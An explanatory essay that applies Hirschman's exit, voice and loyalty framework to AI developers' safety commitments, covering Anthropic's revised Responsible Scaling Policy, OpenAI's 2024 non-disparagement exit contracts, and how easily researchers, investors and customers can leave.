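# Exit and Voice as Checks on AI Developers' Safety Commitments

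## What do exit, voice and loyalty mean for an AI developer's safety commitments?

Exit and voice are two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. The economist Albert O. Hirschman introduced the pair in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, his 1970 book about decline in firms, organisations and states. Exit means ending one's relationship with the organisation by resigning, selling, cancelling or emigrating. Voice means any attempt to change the organisation's conduct, from a private complaint to a public campaign. Loyalty is an attachment that makes members put off leaving and, in Hirschman's account, speak up more.

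One of Hirschman's examples is a public school where the teaching gets worse. One mother moves her daughter to a private school, which is exit. A father keeps his son there and writes to the head about the maths lessons, which is voice. A third parent could also afford a private school, but she attended this one herself, so she shows loyalty by giving it another year and standing for the parents' committee. Later scholars have objected that loyal people may also just keep quiet. People can also combine these responses. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* describes a parent who takes a child out of the school but still attends school board meetings.

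Exit and voice can each lead an organisation to correct itself. Managers notice exit as lost pupils or revenue, and voice as complaints. They look for the cause and, if they can fix it, quality recovers. A complaint gives them more information than a departure, which shows only that something is wrong. Hirschman also expected easy exit to weaken voice, because people who can easily leave have less reason to argue. And he assumed that somebody in charge was listening. Public Books' *Listen Closely* connects this assumption with the optimism of the 1960s, when civil rights, feminist and consumer movements were all gaining ground.

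### Why a safety promise counts as quality

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A safety commitment is a specific promise in such a document, such as pausing development under stated conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, as Anthropic (2026) recounted when it announced the RSP's third version. Governments in California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to publish safety frameworks.

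Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) used what the company calls if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, for the relevant models. ASL-3 included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says that having to comply pushed it to build better classifiers.

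Hirschman's theory starts from a fall in quality, and a promise can be treated as a kind of quality. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that many of the thousands of candidates the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice there. For those people, the practice is part of the job they accepted, so when Anthropic loosens it, their job gets worse, much as the parents' school does. But parents see the results of the lessons all year, whereas a promise to pause may go untested for a long time. Until it is tested, employees mostly have to judge the promise by its wording, and a change in the text is the closest thing to a fall in quality that they can observe.

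### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Under the first RSP, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The core of that pledge, which did not depend on what rivals did, lasted until early 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk below an acceptable level.

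Anthropic's replacement policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declined to commit to the second list on its own. The two lists differ most on AI that could automate AI research. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even users backed by a major state, or malicious insiders, could not use the system to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to log all critical development work, run ambitious security research projects, test its models for bad behaviour and publish what it finds. It adds that it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

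The change introduced two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic publicly grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that would perform at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as complete in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the danger. Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions.

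The promise to delay survives in an appendix about competitors, and there too it hangs on the words "highly capable". Anthropic means a model that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Its working test is whether the model could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. For such models Anthropic describes three scenarios:

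- Anthropic is ahead. It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- The competitors are careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs.
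- A competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

Together, the two promises to delay do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, or one in which Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed one of the old thresholds, it took the cautious course and applied the safeguards. Doubt about competitors now leaves it with no commitment to delay, because both promises require clear or strong evidence.

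Anthropic's first promise ends if a rival has already released a model as good or better, but the second can still apply. If every rival at that level had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to hold back until its own matched them. Some press coverage was less precise than the text. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

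### The reasons, and the objections

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stops while the others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that stopped loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

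In its announcement, Anthropic also described practical problems. The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, partly because stronger models are released before such studies finish. US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company may also be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. RAND, a research institute, judges its own top standard for protecting a model against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

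Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the new version of the policy, defended it in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from binding itself in advance. But he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

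In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance but argued that it had broken promises people relied on. He said this makes it harder for the company, its rivals and governments to trust one another later. In a companion piece, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), he told readers to treat the new document as a plan of action, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

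The two men largely agree on the facts, and both accept that Anthropic could rewrite its policy. Karnofsky's point shows that attentive readers had notice of this. It is a weaker answer to readers who took the pledge at face value, and he grants that it was easy to get the impression of a firmer commitment.

### Worse for whom?

Unlike the parents in the school example, an AI developer's members may disagree about what counts as a decline. When the company loosens a pledge to pause, an investor who wants models on sale sooner gains, while a researcher who joined because of that pledge loses.

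Whether people care more about money or safety doesn't reliably predict which side they take. Karnofsky and Mowshowitz both worry about catastrophic risk but disagree about whether the new version is better. Investors' views are also hard to infer. When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of the next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days, and they rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A share price can move for many reasons, but this rise is some evidence against the idea that shareholders simply want speed.

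Disagreement of this kind interferes with the correction that Hirschman described. Managers act on exit because they lose something when people leave. If a weaker commitment drives out ten researchers and draws in capital that pays for twenty others, the managers may see no loss, or may accept the departures as a consequence of an improvement. Complaints also become harder to use, because some members will ask for the old wording back while others ask for the new wording to go further.

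Part of the difficulty goes away if we count a commitment as weakened when it rules out fewer actions than it used to. We can check that from the text without deciding whether the change was wise. By this test, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, because the pledge now covers fewer cases. Anthropic took on more duties to disclose at the same time, and some people may think that was a good trade.

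### Who can leave, and who can change the rules

Several groups can exit from an AI developer if they dislike such a change:

- Researchers can resign.
- Investors can sell, which became easier for Anthropic's shareholders when the stock began trading on 19 November 2026.
- Customers can cancel and take their work to another company's model.

Outsiders, meaning people whom the developer's systems may harm but who are not its employees, investors or customers, have nothing to cancel or sell.

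Citizens seldom leave their countries, and constitutions protect their voice instead. Constitutional voice rests on a rule the organisation cannot easily change, such as a vote, a veto, a right of appeal or a duty to consult. In the United States, for example, two thirds of both houses of Congress can propose a constitutional amendment, or two thirds of the states can call a convention to propose one. Three quarters of the states must then ratify it, so thirteen states can block it. A president cannot remove the guarantee of free speech by issuing a new version of the constitution.

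Anthropic can amend its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without outside approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees that chooses some of the directors. The Trust cannot veto the change, and the policy gives staff, customers and outsiders no vote. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. The procedure is quick, and the company had amended the February text four times by 8 July 2026, the date of version 3.4, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

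Some of those amendments gave others more say. Version 3.2 lets the Trust request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy. The February text already gave the Trust a stronger power, a veto that applies if Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because its models add little to the dangers that rivals' models pose anyway. In that case, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. But the veto is part of the same policy, and the board can remove it after consulting the Trust.

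The November pause has the same weakness for anyone who wants to rely on it, because management can end it at will. Under the policy since version 3.1, Anthropic explicitly remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and Amodei presented the delay in training as a proactive step. Amodei, too, considers voluntary commitments insufficient. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that he called for legally enforceable standards across the frontier AI industry.

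There are two answers to whether the members of such a company need anything like an amendment rule. The first is that they don't, because exit serves the same purpose. A developer needs skilled researchers, investors and customers, all of whom can go elsewhere, so it has reason to keep the promises they care about, and a rival can win them over by promising more. Amodei gives a small example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose his, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice.

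Second, exit removes the people who would defend a safety commitment from within the firm. The researchers who care most about a weakened commitment are the most likely to resign over it, which leaves fewer people to object when the board next wants to loosen one. Hirschman had the same worry about the school in his example. The parents who could have told the head exactly what had gone wrong were the first to leave, and he thought such a school might do better if they had no private school to go to.

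## How much easier is it to leave an AI developer than a state?

For most people, leaving an AI developer is far easier than leaving a country. An emigrant needs another state's permission to enter and may have to leave behind a home and relatives, whereas a chatbot subscriber can cancel in a few minutes. The difference is smaller for those with more at stake. A researcher who resigns may lose shares or a visa, and a company that has built its product on one developer's model may need months to replace it. Developers also make leaving harder through their contracts. In 2024 OpenAI had to withdraw terms that made it very expensive for staff to leave and then speak freely.

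### Citizens

About 304 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, were living outside their country of birth in 2024, according to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025). The International Organization for Migration's *World Migration Report 2026* (May 2026) uses the same estimate. The share has grown slowly, from 2.6% in 1960 by the Migration Policy Institute's count.

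The figure counts past migration, so it doesn't measure how many people are free to leave. It leaves out an engineer in Toronto who could take a job in New York but prefers Toronto, and someone who wants to emigrate but has failed to get a visa. Some people who left also had little choice. The United Nations puts the number of refugees at 36.9 million at the end of 2024. The count is also a little rough because the UN uses citizenship where a country has no data on birthplace, as Destatis' *304 million migrants worldwide* explains. The total can therefore include people who have never moved.

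Emigrants need another state to admit them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to leave any country but no general right to settle in another. When states close legal routes, some people take irregular and more dangerous ones, according to the International Organization for Migration. Those who settle elsewhere may have to work in a second language, sell a house at a bad time or leave elderly parents behind.

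Emigration can rise sharply when several of these barriers are low. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, gives the example of Irish people who moved to England after the Second World War and found a familiar language and similar surroundings. From 1956 to 1961, about 15 of every 1,000 residents left Ireland each year. Hirschman also described a tie he called "understood complexity". People know their own country's odd habits and how to get things done there, and they lose the use of that knowledge when they leave. An AI researcher who changes developers loses less, because much of what she learned by training language models at one applies at another. The two offices may also be in the same city.

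Hirschman doubted that a state could exist if people could leave it with almost no difficulty. His examples of such easy exit are small bands in the forests and savannahs of Brazil and Africa. In 1944, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described how Nambikuara families in Brazil joined another band when they thought their chief was demanding too much or failing to find food. A band's membership could become unrecognisable within months. An AI developer can survive easier exit than a state can, because it can usually hire a replacement for anyone who leaves.

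### Movable wealth and movable residents

Some citizens have always been more able to leave than others, and the rich could also send their money abroad without going themselves. Hirschman traced how several eighteenth-century writers came to welcome this. Most wealth had been land and buildings, which a ruler could easily find and tax. Trade and finance created wealth that could move, such as ships, company shares and bills of exchange, which were written orders to pay that a merchant could send abroad in place of coins. Montesquieu believed that these bills had forced rulers to govern more wisely, because merchants could send their fortunes abroad before anyone seized them.

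Adam Smith made a similar point about taxes. A landowner has to stay with his land, he wrote, but the owner of capital "is properly a citizen of the world" and will move his money if the tax inspectors become too intrusive. David Hume admired most forms of mobile wealth but disliked Britain's public debt. He complained that its holders had no connection with the state and could enjoy their income anywhere.

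By 1978 Hirschman had come closer to sharing Hume's worry. He accepted that capital still sometimes fled arbitrary rulers, as Montesquieu had hoped. But it often fled countries that planned to tax the rich or spread the gains of growth more evenly, and the threat alone could make such a reform more expensive or stop it. Owners of capital in the largest countries had nowhere better to go, so he expected them to use voice and try to influence public opinion. The threat of exit therefore gives power to whoever can move, whatever their aims.

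Moving to another town is much easier than emigrating, and the economist Charles Tiebout built a theory on this in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). In his model, residents reveal what they want by choosing the town whose taxes and services suit them best, much as shoppers choose between stores. Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know how the towns differ, have many to choose from, and live on dividends, so no job ties them down. He also assumed that one town's services don't affect its neighbours.

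Hirschman objected that people are not equally able to vote with their feet. In the United States, racial discrimination and differences in income had left some residents free to move and others stuck, and he partly blamed this for the decline of the big cities.

AI developers fit some of Tiebout's assumptions better than towns do, since a customer can change models without moving house. They fit others worse, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and those models can harm people who never chose a developer.

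### Researchers

A researcher's cost of leaving depends largely on how much of her pay comes in equity, meaning shares or options to buy them. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in equity, which employees earn, or "vest", in instalments, often over four years. Many companies set a cliff, commonly one year, before which nothing vests. Someone with a four-year grant who resigns after two years gives up half of it. If the company's value has risen tenfold since she joined, that half may be worth many years of salary.

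A rival developer can make up for this loss with a new equity grant, but a university or non-profit generally can't. The equity system therefore makes it cheaper to leave for a competitor than for a job studying or criticising the industry.

Non-compete clauses make leaving harder, because they bar a former employee from joining a rival for a set time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, treats such clauses in employment contracts as void, with narrow exceptions. Employers in the UK, where Google DeepMind is based, do use them, and British courts will enforce a clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. A researcher in London may therefore have to wait months to start a job that one in San Francisco could start right away.

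A milder term, non-solicitation, bars departing employees from recruiting former colleagues or clients for a time. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a former OpenAI employee described being under a time-limited clause of this kind with Alphabet, Google's parent company. Such clauses leave each person free to go but make it harder for a whole team to leave together.

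A researcher from abroad who leaves a firm may also have to leave the country. The American H-1B visa, for skilled workers, depends on a sponsoring employer. When the job ends, the holder normally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or depart. A rival developer may sponsor her quickly, but she can't easily take six months off to write about why she resigned.

Confidentiality agreements limit public exit, though they don't stop anyone from leaving. Employees promise to keep what they learn at work secret, and the promise usually still binds them after they leave. A former OpenAI researcher who later worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in the LessWrong discussion that these agreements hold back more criticism than non-disparagement clauses do, because any criticism based on what someone saw inside the company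 breaks them. The researcher also mentioned softer pressures, such as a developer becoming less willing to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's former colleagues.

These agreements also matter to people who stay. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 and accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which the researchers dispute.

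### OpenAI's exit contracts

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when it is based on public facts. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit paperwork contained such a clause and that it lasted for life. Under the main terms, quoted in Willison (2024), former employees could not criticise OpenAI or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

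OpenAI staff had assumed that their vested shares already belonged to them, like salary they had been paid. Equity often made up most of the pay they expected, and it could be worth millions of dollars. Under these terms, a researcher could keep her vested shares if she resigned quietly, but risked losing them if she spoke openly.

Some people refused to sign anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, implied that he had given up a large sum to leave without signing, according to *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* (Davies, 2024). Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* cites a former employee who put the loss at several times their family's net worth.

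Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Piper published a second report, based on company documents, which North County Cruisers reposted. Kwon had signed a letter telling leavers to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity. Those papers contained the same 60-day rule. They also let OpenAI reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero and decide who could take part in share sales it arranged. The signatures don't prove that Altman had read or remembered these clauses,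 but they make it harder to attribute the terms to an oversight by junior staff.

The documents also show how OpenAI pressed people to sign. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review it, a representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. OpenAI told another employee, who had asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". A third declined to sign and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his shares but told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets people sell their stock. That might have left him with no way to sell his shares.

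The news caused an uproar inside the company. On 22 May Altman and other executives answered questions from staff, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported. The next day OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement language from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the clause was mutual, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The provision ended six days after it became public, having been in place for about five years by Kwon's account.

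The release was broad but inconsistent. Piper wrote in the LessWrong discussion that, apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who had signed earlier sometimes had to ask. She said that OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had a mutual agreement and thought that Anthropic's leaders, some of whom had come from OpenAI, probably did too. One early employee received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but apparently not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so the employee said nothing publicly until OpenAI gave permission.

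OpenAI's assurances about tender offers were vaguer. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell shares at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. Piper wanted a firm promise not to exclude critics from the sales.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, asking it to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted staff from speaking about risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024), a US senator, then asked Altman in a letter for the revised contracts and for records of every request by an employee to give information to federal authorities.

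In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots (Fortune, 2025). Some of them might have done this under the old contract too, but anyone who had signed it would have risked their equity.

### Investors

Shareholders who dislike a listed company's management can follow the Wall Street rule and sell their stock (cited in Hirschman 1974). Selling is much harder in a private company, whose shares don't trade on an exchange. Shareholders have to find a private buyer, often with the company's consent, or wait for a tender offer, possibly for years. The former OpenAI researcher who later worked with METR recalled that chances to sell were infrequent, and that OpenAI didn't let employees donate their shares or give them to colleagues.

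A listing removes this obstacle only gradually for existing shareholders. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, most of them had agreed not to sell for a fixed period, known as a lock-up. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the prospectus schedule as it stood shortly before Anthropic enlarged the offer. Up to 316 million insider shares could become available for sale on the first trading day and roughly 1.6 billion within 76 days, with larger blocks after later financial results. The seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

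Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes a further restriction on Anthropic's employees. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them need a 10b5-1 plan, which fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The SEC requires at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees. The wait is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also stops these employees from selling their shares in protest the day after they hear that the company has dropped a safety commitment, although they can still resign.

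People who bought shares in the offering or on the exchange can sell whenever the market is open, but they may have to sell at a loss. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on their second, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Someone who bought at the opening price and sold at that close would have lost about a fifth of their money. Selling is harder for large holders, because only about 6% of the company trades freely and a big sale could push the price down before they finish.

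### Customers

Individual subscribers have the easiest exit. They can cancel a monthly plan and start using a rival's chatbot the same day, often after trying a free version. They may lose saved conversations and what the system has stored about their preferences, and they will need a little time to get used to the new chatbot.

Businesses find it harder to leave than consumers do. Hirschman's book mostly treated exit as free for customers, but in the 1974 article he admitted that this suits consumer purchases better than deals between firms. A firm that buys a specialised input from one of a few suppliers often spends time and money teaching the supplier what it needs, and has to do so again if it switches. He concluded that buyer and supplier then both have more reason to try voice before exit.

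Suppose a company sells a customer-service assistant that runs on one developer's model. Its engineers could switch the software to another model in an afternoon, but they have written their instructions to suit the first model, connected it to the company's databases and tested it on thousands of awkward requests. The new model may fail where the old one passed, so they have to test everything again. If they fine-tuned the old model (trained it further on their own examples), they usually can't take the result with them. The company may also have committed to a minimum spend, and its clients may want to approve the new supplier.

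A business can make leaving easier by designing its product to work with several models from the start, or by buying access through a cloud service that offers models from more than one developer. Not every firm has the time or staff to do this. But a developer may still listen more to a business that can't leave quickly than to a subscriber who can, because it would notice losing a large account.

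### The groups compared

In this table, "formal voice" means a right, based on a law, a company rule or a contract, to take part or object. The times are approximate.

| Group | Cost of exit | Speed of exit | Formal voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens leaving a country | High: entry permission, language, family, property | Months or years | In a democracy, votes, courts and constitutional rights |
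| Residents moving to another town | Moderate: housing, schools, perhaps a job | Weeks or months | Local elections |
| Researchers | Unvested shares, and for some a visa or a non-compete period | Days or weeks to resign, but sometimes months before joining a rival | Usually no vote on safety commitments |
| Investors in a private developer | Few buyers, and perhaps a lower price | Until a private sale or the next tender offer, possibly years | Depends on the shares and the contract |
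| Investors in a listed developer | Any loss at the market price | Minutes for freely tradable shares, up to a year or so for some locked-up ones | Depends on the class of share |
| Individual subscribers | Low: saved history and a little time | Minutes | No vote, only contract and consumer rights |
| Businesses built on one model | Rebuilding and retesting the product, and any minimum spending | Weeks or months | Whatever they negotiate in the contract |
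| Outsiders | They have no relationship to end | They cannot exit | None inside the developer, though they may vote as citizens |

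## When does leaving correct an organisation, and when does it silence dissent?

Departures correct an organisation when they hurt it enough to make its managers act but leave it the time and money to recover. They silence dissent when the people who complain most leave and the managers can do without them. AI researchers can resign easily, so either could happen after a developer weakens a safety commitment, depending largely on who leaves first and how quickly the company can replace them.

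### When managers respond to departures

Hirschman thought that a firm needs both alert customers, whose departure signals a problem, and inert ones, whose money keeps the firm in business while it fixes the problem. Suppose a bakery switches to cheaper flour, and a tenth of its customers notice and go elsewhere. The owner sees her takings drop and returns to the old flour. In the meantime, purchases by the other nine tenths, who hardly noticed the change, cover the rent.

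Losing customers can fail to make a bakery's owner improve her bread. If a rich uncle covers every shortfall, she may not care about the takings. If all her customers leave in the first week, she goes bankrupt before she can change the flour. If workers from a new office next door replace the customers who left, her takings never fall, so she may not learn that anyone was unhappy.

A well-funded AI developer is unlikely to run out of time to correct itself when researchers leave. It can survive losing many of them, and it can restore a deleted sentence to a policy far more quickly than a school can find good maths teachers.

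Money is a greater obstacle to correction through exit, because it shields a company from the effects of resignations. A researcher's departure doesn't immediately reduce sales. It may delay a model by some weeks or increase recruitment spending, but a firm with billions of dollars can withstand both. Its investors eventually want a return, though, and may lose patience.

A developer with thousands of applicants can fill most vacancies, though a new employee may take months to become as useful as the old one. An engineer who has spent three years on a company's training software knows which faults can ruin a training run, and she takes much of that knowledge with her when she leaves. Departures therefore put the most pressure on a developer when they come from the few people whose knowledge is scarce, and those people may not be the ones who care about the safety commitment.

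### Why the strongest critics leave first

Hirschman began with a puzzle about the Nigerian railways in the 1960s. Trains should have beaten lorries at carrying groundnuts about 800 miles from the north to the ports, yet the railways performed poorly and kept losing traffic. According to The Conference Board's summary of his explanation, the businesses with cargo to ship were potentially the most vocal customers, but they had quickly moved to lorries. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so the lost revenue didn't trouble the managers much.

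Exit and voice had therefore both failed to correct the railways. Losing customers didn't hurt the managers, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained. Hirschman suspected that the railways might have improved more without the lorries, because the merchants would then have had to press the government for reform. But a railway with no competitors can also stay bad for decades, and the merchants might have had little influence. The merchants were probably better off with the lorries in any case. The harm fell on taxpayers and on people who still needed the train.

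He saw the same pattern in public schools. The members who care most about the declining quality leave first, which we can call selective exit. It doesn't happen with every kind of decline. When a private school raises its fees, the first families to leave are those who barely thought it worth the old price. But when its teaching gets worse, the first to leave may be those who valued the teaching most, because for them the decline is like a very large rise in fees.

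The same difference applies to an AI developer's staff. If the company cuts everyone's pay by 5%, it loses people who had nearly taken another job anyway, and their views on safety will vary, whereas weakening a promise to pause development drives out people who cared about that promise.

Selective exit also requires somewhere better to go. Parents at the best private school in town have no better school to choose, so Hirschman expected them to stay and complain when it declined. By the same reasoning, a researcher at the developer she considers most careful has less reason to move to a rival. She could still go to a university or a non-profit, but she would give up more than by joining a rival. Selective exit should therefore be a bigger problem at a developer with middling safety commitments than at the one with the best.

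The economist Milton Friedman took a more favourable view of exit. He wanted the state to give parents vouchers for any approved school. According to a passage from Hirschman's book quoted in Washington Monthly, Friedman argued that parents could then express their views "directly" by withdrawing a child, whereas most parents at the time had to use "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman called this a near perfect example of economists' bias towards exit. He joked that someone with less training in economics might suppose that the direct way to express a view is to express it.

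Friedman's voucher proposal addresses one fault of the Nigerian railways, which was that managers had little reason to care when customers left. Under vouchers, a school loses money with every child who leaves, so its managers have a reason to care. But the most demanding parents still leave, as the railways' most demanding customers did, and Hirschman thought that losing their voice would probably do more harm than their exit did good. The balance may differ from school to school, depending on how much the money matters to the head and how well she would have listened to complaints.

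An AI developer falls somewhere between the railway and the voucher school. Investors can cover its losses for years regardless of performance, though no government does. A researcher's departure, unlike a pupil's, doesn't automatically reduce the organisation's income.

Hirschman also saw selective exit in social mobility. He quoted the sociologist Nathan Hare, who argued that token integration took many of the most promising members out of the Black community and weakened its "collective thrust". In Tokugawa Japan, upper-class families sometimes adopted promising children from lower classes. Hirschman thought this could make the upper class more secure than strict separation would, because the lower classes lost their most likely leaders. An AI developer might benefit similarly by hiring its most able critics from universities and non-profits. They could then argue with its managers directly,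 but confidentiality agreements would limit what they could say in public.

### When rivals get worse together

Exit is least effective when every competitor gets worse at about the same time. Each firm loses unhappy customers to its rivals and gains the rivals' unhappy customers. No firm's revenue falls, so none has a reason to improve. Hirschman thought customers might even do better with a monopoly, because they would stop searching for a better firm and start complaining to the one they had.

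Suppose three AI developers drop their promises to pause in the same spring. Fifty researchers leave each company in protest, and each company hires fifty of those who left the other two. All three then have as many experienced staff as before, and none has restored its promise.

This kind of decline is plausible among the leading developers because there are only a few of them, they compete for the same customers and staff, and several have adopted similar safety frameworks. Anthropic also gives competitors' behaviour as a reason for limiting its own commitments. If companies treat a competitor's weaker promise as a reason to weaken their own, their commitments will tend to decline together.

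Researchers have some advantages over the customers in Hirschman's account. They can read the published safety frameworks and ask friends at other companies how closely managers follow them, so they may realise sooner that moving won't help. Those who do move bring their complaints with them, so a developer that recruits people who left a rival over safety may face similar objections from its new staff.

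### What happens to members who can't leave

Captive members have no acceptable alternative, so they can only use voice or put up with the decline. Many theorists assumed that organisations could ignore them. In the economist Harold Hotelling's model, two rival shops on a street move towards the middle. Each expects to keep the customers at its own end, who have nowhere closer to go. Later writers used the model to explain why two political parties might offer similar policies.

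Hirschman argued that voters with nowhere else to go have the most reason to argue inside their party. They attend meetings, volunteer and put pressure on its leaders. A party that listens to them more than to voters who might switch will move towards their positions, even if it loses votes in the middle. His example was the Republican Party in 1964, which nominated the strongly conservative Barry Goldwater and lost the presidential election by a wide margin.

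At an AI developer, the captive members include employees with large unvested share grants and those whose visas depend on the company. They won't necessarily defend safety commitments. An employee whose savings are mostly in company shares may want looser commitments if she expects faster releases to raise the share price, or stricter ones if she fears an accident would destroy the company. Researchers who believe every rival is less careful are also partly captive, and will tend to argue for stricter rules.

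A company will drift in either direction only if its managers listen to people who can't leave, and a developer with plenty of money and applicants can ignore them. Outsiders can't even argue in internal meetings.

### How loyalty delays departure

Loyal members usually stay because they hope they or someone else can fix the organisation's problems. Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful when leaving was easy. If two organisations are nearly the same, people will move between them over small complaints, and neither will receive much criticism. Someone who stays out of loyalty gives her organisation time to improve, even if her attachment looks irrational. AI developers are often similar enough for loyalty to matter in this way.

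Loyalty can also keep people quiet. Hirschman argued that immigrants to the United States had sacrificed so much to move, through broken ties and painful adjustment, that they felt compelled to like the country. They put off admitting their doubts, and when they no longer could, they used voice with unusual force to make the country live up to its image. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job and defended her employer to sceptical friends may behave similarly. Her complaint may be powerful when it comes, but the board may already have approved the new policy.

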